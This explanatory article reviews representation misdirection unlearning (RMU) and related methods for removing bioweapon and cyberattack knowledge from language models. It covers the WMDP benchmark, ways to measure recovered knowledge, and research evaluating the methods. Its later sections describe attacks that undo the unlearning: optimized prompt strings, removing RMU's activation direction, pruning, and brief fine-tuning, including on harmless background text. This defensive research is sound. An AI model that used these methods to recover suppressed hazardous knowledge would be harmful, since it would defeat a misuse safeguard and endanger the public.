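# Latent adversarial training with representation misdirection for unlearning weapons knowledge in language models

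## What does it mean to remove weapons knowledge from a language model, and how is it measured?

Latent adversarial training with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU-LAT) is a method for removing knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks from a language model. It combines two techniques from 2024. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that text on those subjects scrambles its internal state, and latent adversarial training adds an adversary that tries to undo the scrambling during training. Both belong to machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact.

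A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The vectors it computes at each layer are its activations. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector it receives. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and it carries a disturbance at an early layer to all the later ones.

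The weights are the stored numbers that determine which corrections the layers compute. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller collection of texts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of narrow matrices beside each large one, whose product is added to the large one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA pair of rank 8 for the same matrix holds about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers makes fine-tuning easier for developers and for anyone who wants to undo a developer's changes.

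### Refusals, removal and access

The main safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the refusal) can bring it out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued for removal as a further safeguard, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer contains. A developer could also filter hazardous texts out of the data before training the model, but most people who work with a model do not control that stage, and as Li and colleagues point out, later fine-tuning can put the information back.

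Removing weapons knowledge also makes a model less useful to virologists and security engineers, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted professionals.

How much protection removal gives depends on the attacker's access to the model. A user of a chat service can only send prompts, so they are limited to input attacks, which try to recover the knowledge by changing the text given to the model. A business customer may also have fine-tuning access, where the provider trains a private copy on the customer's data. That data could reteach the removed knowledge, but the provider still holds the weights and can repeat the unlearning before serving the copy. Li and colleagues rely on this option when they exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from the threats they claim to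 cover. The option protects only if providers repeat the unlearning for every customised model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and mount a tampering attack, which means changing the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), activations or weights. The most obvious tampering attack is relearning, a brief fine-tune that brings the removed knowledge back. Li and colleagues state that unlearning on their benchmark does not address relearning for open models.

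The word "remove" can also overstate what a method achieves. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three depths of removal. In behavioural suppression, the model stops expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the traces of the knowledge in the model's internal representations grow weaker. True forgetting would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the relevant texts. The survey holds that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting and finds that none of the method families it reviewed achieves it. Retraining a large model for comparison is too expensive, so in practice researchers judge removal by the model's answers to questions before and after they attack it.

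### The WMDP benchmark

The usual test of weapons knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to write.

A public test of weapons knowledge could spread that knowledge, so the benchmark's designers asked about material close to it: precursors, neighbours and components. Academics and technical consultants first outlined the stages of an attack, then wrote questions on what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The designers removed anything a domain expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

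This caution raises doubt about whether a test of neighbouring knowledge tracks the dangerous kind. To check, Li and colleagues took 122 biology questions that the filtering had removed as too sensitive to publish and gave them to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning. Both times, accuracy on these private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, but the check covered only one model and one unlearning method, and with 122 questions the sampling error is roughly eight percentage points either way.

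Unlearning also requires two sets of training texts. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains ordinary texts on which the model's behaviour must stay the same. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from papers in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They also collected harmless biology and computing texts as retain sets, but used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. Because Wikitext is so general, the training does not teach the model to distinguish dangerous virology from textbook virology.

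The model never trains on the test questions, so a lower score should mean it has lost knowledge of the subject, not just the answers to particular questions. In biology, however, the questions are not fully independent of the training data, because the biology forget set includes the papers the question writers worked from.

The WMDP benchmark includes chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues did not run unlearning experiments on them. They considered WMDP-Chem useful for measuring hazardous knowledge but were less sure that removing that knowledge would be worth the damage to a model's general ability.

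The test software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. Guessing gives 25%, so that is the target for unlearning. On the 1,273 biology questions, a score between about 22.5% and 27.5% is hard to tell from guessing. A score well below that range would be suspicious, since a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them consistently.

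### Checks on general ability

A model that outputs noise also scores 25%, so every unlearning result needs a separate measure of general ability. The most common test is MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge across 57 subjects (*ICCU*, 2026). AGIEval uses questions from exams written for people, such as college entrance and law school admission tests. MT-Bench tests conversation, which multiple-choice questions leave out. The model holds short multi-turn conversations, and a stronger model grades its replies on a scale up to 10.

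Different tests can show very different amounts of damage from unlearning. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, which looks like moderate damage. But the model could barely hold a conversation, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

An average score can also hide the loss of a whole subject. If the 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a fall from 60% to 25% in virology alone would lower the overall score by about 0.6 points. A paper can therefore report that general ability survived when the model has lost all its knowledge of a neighbouring legitimate subject, and the loss will be visible only in the scores by subject.

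### What a multiple-choice proxy misses

According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a high score does not make it dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticizes WMDP for testing only recall of hazardous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that in biology, accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in the laboratory, and that test questions resembling a model's training data can inflate its score.

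A more specific weakness of the format is that models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, gave three models only the answer options for WMDP-Bio. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 items (31.81%), whereas three independent guessers would all be right on about 20. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since one of the models, Llama 3.3, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. The remaining 868 questions now form a stricter version, WMDP-Bio Robust.

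Some of those correct answers may reflect knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can sometimes infer the missing question from the options and then answer it. Other correct answers come from shallow cues, such as one option that differs from the rest.

If most of the 405 are shallow, a test-taker who knew nothing about the subject but could exploit those items, and guessed on the rest, would score about 49% on the biology test, rather than 25%. An unlearned model that scores near 25% has therefore probably lost facts and also stopped using clues that require no knowledge of the subject. Small models may never have picked up all of these clues, so 49% is an upper estimate for them. Even so, a score at chance may mean that the model's processing breaks down on this kind of text, which is different from never having read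 about the subject.

### WMDP in 2026

WMDP remains a standard test for unlearning. Shankar and colleagues list it among the field's main benchmarks, and new methods such as *ICCU* are still tested on it. But the strongest models now score close to its maximum, which leaves much less room to measure how dangerous they are. In 2024 GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology and 55.3% on cybersecurity in tests by Li and colleagues. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's August model scores 90.0% on biology, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity with its safeguards off. Its predecessor, Grok 4.5, scored 90.9% on biology, so the newer model is level or slightly worse on that subject. Older open models are not far behind. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

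xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 91% on biology, compared with a human baseline of 61%, but warns that such baselines probably underestimate specialists. Yet xAI judged that Grok 4.6, which scored 90%, stays below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which fits the caution about inferring danger from a high score. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals, reports that most frontier firms now run their own proprietary biosecurity evaluations.

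WMDP is still useful for unlearning research, which needs only a measurable difference between a model's scores before and after unlearning. The maximum difference depends on the model. Zephyr-7B starts at 63.7% on biology and 44.0% on cybersecurity, so its scores can fall by at most 39 points on biology and 19 on cybersecurity before they reach chance.

### The recovered share

An attack on an unlearned model produces a third accuracy, to set beside the original one and the one after unlearning. The recovered share puts the three together:

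recovered share = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

It is 0% when the attack wins back nothing and 100% when the model scores as well as it did before unlearning.

A hypothetical model answers 65% of the biology questions correctly. Method A lowers its accuracy to 45%, and an attack raises it to 55%, recovering 10 of the 20 lost points, or 50%. Method B lowers the original model's accuracy to 25%, and the same attack raises it to 35%, recovering 10 of the 40 lost points, or 25%.

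| | Original | After unlearning | After attack | Points regained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 65% | 45% | 55% | 10 | 50% |
| Method B | 65% | 25% | 35% | 10 | 25% |

The share has halved, although the attack raised accuracy by the same amount. Method B's better figure comes entirely from its larger initial drop in accuracy, so it is not evidence that B resists the attack more strongly. A developer would still prefer B, because the attacked model ends at 35% rather than 55%. Resistance to attack and the knowledge left afterward are separate measures, and assessing both requires all three accuracies.

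The recovered share also magnifies noise when the model had few points to lose. Zephyr-7B had 19 points to lose on cybersecurity, so a random change of two points in the attacked score moves its recovered share by more than ten percentage points.

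## How does representation misdirection suppress knowledge?

RMU scores a model on its activations at one chosen layer, while ordinary fine-tuning scores it on the words it predicts. RMU changes the weights until forget-set text produces activations that the later layers cannot use. Li and colleagues based the method on the idea that activations encode what a model knows, so changing them should change what it can answer.

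### The loss, step by step

Before training, the developer freezes a copy of the model, chooses a layer ℓ and draws one random vector u. Each entry of u comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the developer rescales the vector to length 1. Multiplying u by a number c gives a target of length c, which stays the same throughout training. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The model reads text from the forget set. For every token, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activation at layer ℓ and the target c·u.
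2. The model and its frozen copy both read the same text from the retain set. For every token, the retain loss is the squared distance between their activations at layer ℓ.
3. The optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the two.

With h(t) for the activation of token t in the model under training and h₀(t) for its activation in the frozen copy, the full loss is:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

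forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

The weight α sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes to the model's activations on ordinary text. Suppose activations have only two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 5, so the target is (3, 4). A forget-set token at (1, 0) contributes 4 + 16 = 20 to the loss. A retain-set token that has drifted by 0.1 in one entry contributes only 0.01 before weighting, but an α of 1,200 raises that to 12, more than half the loss from leaving the forget-set token where it was.

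For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. For two larger open models, they used layer 7, c = 300 and α = 1,600 (Mixtral-8x7B) and layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350 (Yi-34B). Training changes only the MLPs, the blocks that process each token's vector separately, in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which are layers 5, 6 and 7 in Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues assumed that the MLPs store the knowledge. Restricting training this way also saves memory, because the loss doesn't depend on any layer after ℓ. To remove both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, the developer alternates updates between the two subjects. Training runs are short, and the search over settings covered runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates.

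### Why one scrambled layer is enough

The layers after ℓ receive information about the prompt only through the activations at layer ℓ. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method, explains that if every forget-set token reaches the same target, the later layers receive the same input regardless of the text, so the model must answer different questions in the same way. On a four-option test, its choice then no longer depends on the question, and its score falls to about 25%.

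Training brings the activations near the target without making them identical, so they do not collapse completely. Li and colleagues place more emphasis on the length of the activations. An earlier version of their method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations longer, and a random direction with the same target length worked just as well. In Yi-34B, activations on forget-set text grew sharply after about 200 updates, while those on harmless biology and computing text stayed about as long as before. The later layers process such long vectors poorly, probably because most current models rescale a vector before each layer uses it. When one large shared component dominates the vector, rescaling makes the other components very small.

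The direction can change other behaviour even when it makes no difference to forgetting. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truth. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned, but they also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random direction for offering no control over meaning, and instead weights the push by how important each entry of the activation is.

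RMU must also use the same weights to scramble activations on hazardous text and preserve them on Wikipedia text, so the few trained layers act partly as a detector. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), this detector is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears, the model distorts its activations for every later token in the prompt.

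RMU can suppress knowledge without removing it from the model. It changes the weights of only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### The results of 2024

Li and colleagues tested RMU on the three models, with these accuracies before and after unlearning (in %):

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
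|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU removed 82–89% of the above-chance accuracy in biology and 79–84% in cybersecurity. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by at most two points, and the MT-Bench score by at most 0.23. No older method did nearly as well on Zephyr-7B. SSD, for example, left biology accuracy at 50.2% and still cut MMLU to 40.7%.

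The biology scores all stayed above 30%, so the unlearned models were not just guessing. The larger problem, shown in the last two columns, is that virology fell to chance in two of the three models and computer security lost between 20 and 38 points. Scores fell much less in subjects a little further from the forget set. In Zephyr-7B, college biology went from 68.1% to 63.2%, and chemistry, which was not in the forget set, stayed at 45.8% on WMDP-Chem. The damage is concentrated around the forget set, but it affects textbook knowledge of the subject as well as dangerous knowledge.

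Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the model might hold but not express. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But RMU has already scrambled the activations by layer 7, and the later layers cannot retrieve a fact from scrambled input even if their weights still contain it. One would therefore expect the same probe result whether RMU removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

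### The choice of layer and coefficient

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried to explain why RMU works and when it fails. Their analysis assumes that unlearning succeeds, so that every forget-set activation at layer ℓ equals c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for all the layers after ℓ, and W for the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. To a first approximation, the scores are then:

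scores ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

where J is the derivative of g at the target. The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt. Only the second varies, and by assumption it is noise. A model in this state should produce wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence.

To check the prediction about confidence, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, had it generate 30 tokens for each question, and recorded the top token's score at each step. After RMU, these scores were lower and less spread out. Raising c pulled the activations closer to the direction of u and cut WMDP accuracy faster, but large values of c also significantly reduced MMLU accuracy.

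The right value of c depends on the layer. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text start out shorter than 6.5, and training lengthens them towards that target. In the later layers they are already longer than 6.5, and training leaves their length unchanged and the forget loss high. Dang and colleagues report the pattern without fully explaining it. One plausible reason is that a layer can only add to the running sum it receives. To lengthen a vector, it can add the same large vector to every token, but to shorten one it has to cancel the earlier layers' contributions, which differ from token to token.

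Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed target length c with β × ‖h₀‖, where ‖h₀‖ is the length of the frozen model's activation on that forget-set text and β is a fixed multiplier (they used 5). This makes the target longer than the original activation at every layer, so the developer no longer has to search for a new c each time the layer changes. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, against 28.8% on both for ordinary RMU in the same experiments. MMLU accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary RMU.

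Dang and colleagues say that the variant makes unlearning effective at most layers, but their results on other models are less consistent. In Llama-3-8B, which starts at 71.2% on biology, unlearning at layer 5 lowered the score to 28.2%, while unlearning at any of layers 10 to 13 left it above 62%. In Yi-6B, unlearning at layer 7 or 9 lowered the biology score to about 26%, but unlearning at layer 8 left it at 63.3%. A developer therefore still has to try several layers and test each result.

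### Does RMU blind an attacker, or remove the knowledge?

In 2024 the main evidence that RMU resists attack came from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a prompt search that adds a string of tokens to a question and improves the string step by step. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate how far swapping each token would move the model towards the wanted answer, then tries the most promising swaps and keeps the best. Li and colleagues ran GCG on Yi-34B with one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. It succeeded on both in fewer than 50 steps against the original model, but it had produced only gibberish against the RMU model after 2,500 steps, more than seven hours of computing on a high-end processor.

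Dang and colleagues explain this failure with the same assumption as before, that hazardous text always produces an activation of c·u plus a tiny error at layer ℓ. Changing a token would then hardly affect that activation or anything computed after it, so the gradient with respect to every token would be close to zero. The attacker would have no useful information about which swap to make and would end up trying bad ones.

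This is a reasonable explanation of why the search struggled, but a poor reason to think the knowledge is gone. GCG ranks possible token swaps against each other, so even a very small gradient would guide it if the ranking were right. The derivation shows that the gradient is small, but it implies that the ranking is wrong only if ε is pure noise, and a trained network's errors could easily retain a little information about the question.

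The assumption also covers only text that RMU has already scrambled, whereas an attacker looks for wording that RMU fails to scramble. Flat gradients make such wording harder to find from inside the scrambled region, but they don't rule it out, and a detector that reacts to keywords may well miss some of it.

There is also little experimental support. Dang and colleagues ran no attack of their own and cite as implicit confirmation the test by Li and colleagues, which used two questions on one model. They also note that their analysis leaves out black-box jailbreaks, which need only prompts. Anyone who can compute gradients through a model normally has its weights, and can fine-tune it instead of searching for prompts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can easily reverse RMU's changes to activations, because they are mostly along the directions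 in which activations already vary most.

The search would fail on a model that had lost its knowledge, but it would also fail on a model whose layer 7 was scrambled and whose later layers still held every fact. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

### Side effects on harmless knowledge

The drop in virology raised the question of how selective RMU is. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on the forget set, Wikipedia articles, and harmless text from the same fields as the forget set (general biology and programming), which the model ought to keep.

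Ataee and Triantafillou's main measure, CoFi, tracks how unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights. The sensitivity to each weight is the squared gradient of the model's prediction error, averaged over a set of texts. CoFi is the percentage by which the whole list of sensitivities changes during unlearning. A high value means that the model processes the texts differently. CoFi does not measure a loss of accuracy, and Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a high value does not prove the knowledge has gone.

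For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, CoFi was 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on the harmless neighbouring text and 0.24% on Wikipedia. Of the 12 methods, only RMU both clearly changed the model and changed it more on the forget set than on the neighbouring text. But the gap of 1.01 points is smaller than the ±1.19 uncertainty on the neighbouring figure. In the breakdown by subject, the gap comes entirely from cybersecurity, while the two biology figures are nearly equal at 5.98% and 6.03%. A separate check on biology alone found a small gap of 0.85 points.

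Ataee and Triantafillou report relative drops in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as a 50% drop. RMU's accuracy dropped 48.4% on WMDP and 27.9% on a group of neighbouring MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). Methods that wrecked the model altogether had drops of 57% to 59% on the neighbouring subjects, which is roughly the largest drop possible. By that standard, RMU's 27.9% drop means it destroyed nearly half of what the model knew about those subjects.

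The same spillover appears in running text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and after RMU it rose about 10,000-fold on the forget set and about 100-fold on harmless biology and programming text. It did not change on Wikipedia, which was also the retain set, so a developer who checked for damage only there would find none.

Adaptive RMU was less selective. Its drop on WMDP was somewhat larger, at 53.9%, but its drop on the neighbouring subjects almost matched it, at 49.2%. The 1.8-point drop in overall MMLU that Dang and colleagues accepted for stronger forgetting on Zephyr-7B may therefore understate the loss of other knowledge.

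The pattern also varies between models. On Zephyr-7B, RMU changed CoFi by more than 20% on both the forget set and the neighbouring text, with the larger change on the neighbouring text. On Qwen3-32B, it had almost no effect. The evaluation lists a single coefficient for RMU, 6.5, whereas Li and colleagues had used 300 for a model similar in size to Qwen3-32B. The results of Dang and colleagues suggest why 6.5 might fail on a large model whose activations are already longer than the target.

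These figures come from a modified version of Li and colleagues' RMU. Ataee and Triantafillou trained LoRA matrices in the attention blocks and MLPs of every layer, whereas the original changes only the MLPs of three layers. This could spread the damage more widely, but the original results on virology and computer security also show spillover, so the modification is not its only cause. The wider changes did not make the forgetting permanent either, since a brief fine-tune on 50 forget-set documents restored about 27 points of accuracy on WMDP.

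Using harmless biology and computing text as the retain set, which Li and colleagues had decided against, does not solve the problem. When Dang and colleagues tried it with Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, unlearning mostly failed. At layer 7, biology accuracy stayed at 62.6%, about a point below the original model. It fell substantially at only three layers, where MMLU accuracy also fell, to between 29% and 38%. They attribute the failure to the large overlap in vocabulary between the hazardous and harmless texts. If the early layers distinguish hazardous text largely by its words, training cannot disrupt their representations of a paper on dangerous viruses without also disrupting those of a virology textbook.

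## How easily does knowledge come back after representation misdirection alone?

The failed prompt search did not settle whether RMU removes knowledge, and from mid-2024 other groups tried stronger attacks. They attacked models trained with RMU alone, so their results show what a model also trained with latent adversarial training would have to withstand.

### Attacks on prompts, activations and weights

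Arditi and Chughtai (2024) made an early attempt to recover the knowledge in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They describe RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever hazardous text appears. Removing this junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Some knowledge could not be recovered this way, so they concluded that RMU also has a deeper effect.

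Later results leave less room for a deeper effect. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B in five ways. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions the original model scored 42.6% and the RMU model 27.7%. The attacks had these results:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Reads each layer's activations as if they were the last layer's | 30.0% | 15% |
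| Enhanced GCG | Searches for a string of text to put before the question | 35.3% | 51% |
| Orthogonalization | Removes the direction that RMU added to the activations | 41.6% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on five forget-set texts | 41.7% | 94% |
| Pruning | Switches off neurons that suppress the answers | 41.8% | 95% |

Orthogonalization, fine-tuning and pruning restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and the differences between them are within sampling error. They also did no further damage to general ability, as MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the RMU model's 57.1%. The logit lens recovered little, probably because, like the linear probes, it only reads activations that RMU has scrambled.

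The biology results are similar. RMU had lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on ten texts raised it to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss. The texts came from WMDP's collection of harmless biology texts, so although Łucki and colleagues call them "unrelated", they were unrelated only to weapons. The attack made three passes over the ten texts, one text at a time, for a total of 30 updates, far fewer than the unlearning takes.

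Orthogonalization shows why so little training is enough. When the attackers used the original model's activations to find RMU's direction, removing it raised biology accuracy to 64.9%, slightly above the original model's accuracy. Removing it only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU trains, gave the same full recovery, and removing it at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. If most of the suppression lies along one direction per layer, a small correction that undoes it for one text will undo it for most others. Arditi and Chughtai may have failed to recover some of the knowledge because their method did not remove all of the junk that was suppressing it.

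Orthogonalization works less well when the attacker lacks the original model. Łucki and colleagues reached 52.5% to 54.6% on biology by instead comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous and harmless text. A developer who never released the original weights would therefore have some protection against orthogonalization, but not against fine-tuning, which does not need them.

Łucki and colleagues also explain why the earlier prompt search had failed. RMU's noise disrupts the signal that standard GCG follows, so their enhanced version also rewards strings that bring the activations closer to the original model's. It raised biology accuracy to 53.9%, a recovered share of 70%, by changing only the input. They warn that unlearning methods based on noise can look stronger than they are when tested with standard GCG. Finding the string requires access to both models' weights, but anyone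 can then paste it into a prompt as ordinary text.

Simpler changes to the prompt raise scores much less. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reworded or translated the questions, which raised the biology scores of RMU models to 29% at most. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found no significant change.

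### Testing on facts the attacker never had

If accuracy rises after fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish between these explanations.

They define removal strictly. Suppose a model has unlearned the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Mathematically, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, so no analysis of the weights could reveal which year is correct.

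Nobody can measure that directly in a large model, so the test approximates it:

1. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that are independent of each other, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. The developer unlearns all of them.
3. The tester splits the facts at random into a training set T, with 80% of them, and a held-out set V, with the other 20%.
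4. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
5. The tester measures accuracy on V.

For example, the test materials include the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Training on the first fact cannot teach a model the second, so if the model then gives the correct date for Pac-Man, that date must still have been in its weights. Training on T can uncover V because the developer applied the same unlearning to both sets, so undoing the suppression on one tends to undo it on the other. If unlearning had removed the facts, accuracy on V would stay near chance however well the model relearned T.

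This independence also lets the attacker train on more data. In an ordinary relearning test, training on many documents risks teaching the model the answers, but training on only a few may miss knowledge that a longer attack would recover. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157, then repeated this with a second split and averaged the two results.

To get independent facts from WMDP, the researchers removed questions that tested a skill through a shared template and questions that closely resembled another, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They also used dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and invented birthdays. For unlearning, they rewrote the questions as plain text, so the attack and the test used a different format from the unlearning.

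On Llama 3 8B, the attack recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy for RMU and two other methods. This figure is for knowledge from the model's original training, after unlearning mild enough that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it should keep. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates of events strongly enough that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the attack still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

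The 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning, so it is not a recovered share. This ratio cancels out any gain that both models get from practising the question format, but it gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 64%, a model that scores 25% by guessing already has a rate of 39%. If unlearning lowers the score from 64% to 27%, a rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 56% after the attack and a recovered share of 79%.

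For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate fell below 35% with the two other methods but stayed high with RMU. A model has to learn these birthdays by fine-tuning before it can unlearn them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so tests on invented facts are easier and can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

A low score on V would not have proved that the knowledge was removed, because if a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T would not help recover those in V. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to hide some invented birthdays while still giving others. The attack raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect fairly fine-grained hiding, at least in this artificial example.

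*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeated the held-out test on RMU in 2026, with these results (accuracies in %, MMLU originally 65.1):

| Facts | Original | After RMU | After attack | Recovered share | MMLU after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% | 52.8 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% | 45.5 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% | 56.8 |

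Over a third of the lost biology accuracy did not return. RMU may have removed more knowledge in this case, but it had also cut MMLU accuracy by almost 20 points, far more than Deeb and Roger allowed in their main result. The model may have lost much else along with biology.

### Recovery from harmless text

Attackers may not need any of the removed facts to restore a model's knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the topics, and had a language model write general background from them. They filtered out anything that answered a test question directly. Most of their WMDP experiments used other unlearning methods, but they also tested Zephyr-7B after RMU. RMU had lowered its multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and fine-tuning on the background text raised it to 48.1%, recovering 83% of the loss.

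The attack hardly improved the model's written answers. Hu and colleagues removed the answer options from 70 multiple-choice questions, had the model answer in its own words, and used GPT-4 to grade the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92, the RMU model 1.89 and the attacked model 2.24. Most of the attacked model's replies repeated a single token. When the attackers wiped the layer that RMU had corrupted before fine-tuning, the average score for written answers rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%.

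Łucki and colleagues found a similar gap with their prompt strings. The strings that worked best on multiple-choice questions did not always restore the model's ability to converse, and when a string did, the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. A restored WMDP score therefore shows that knowledge survives in the weights, but getting usable instructions may take more work. The wiped-layer result suggests that this extra work is small for an attacker who knows where RMU acted.

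Hu and colleagues tested how closely the training text must relate to the removed knowledge to bring it back. They studied gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to predict forget-set text badly. Accuracy was 24.7% after unlearning. Training on related background text raised it to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German, while training on gibberish left it at 25.1%.

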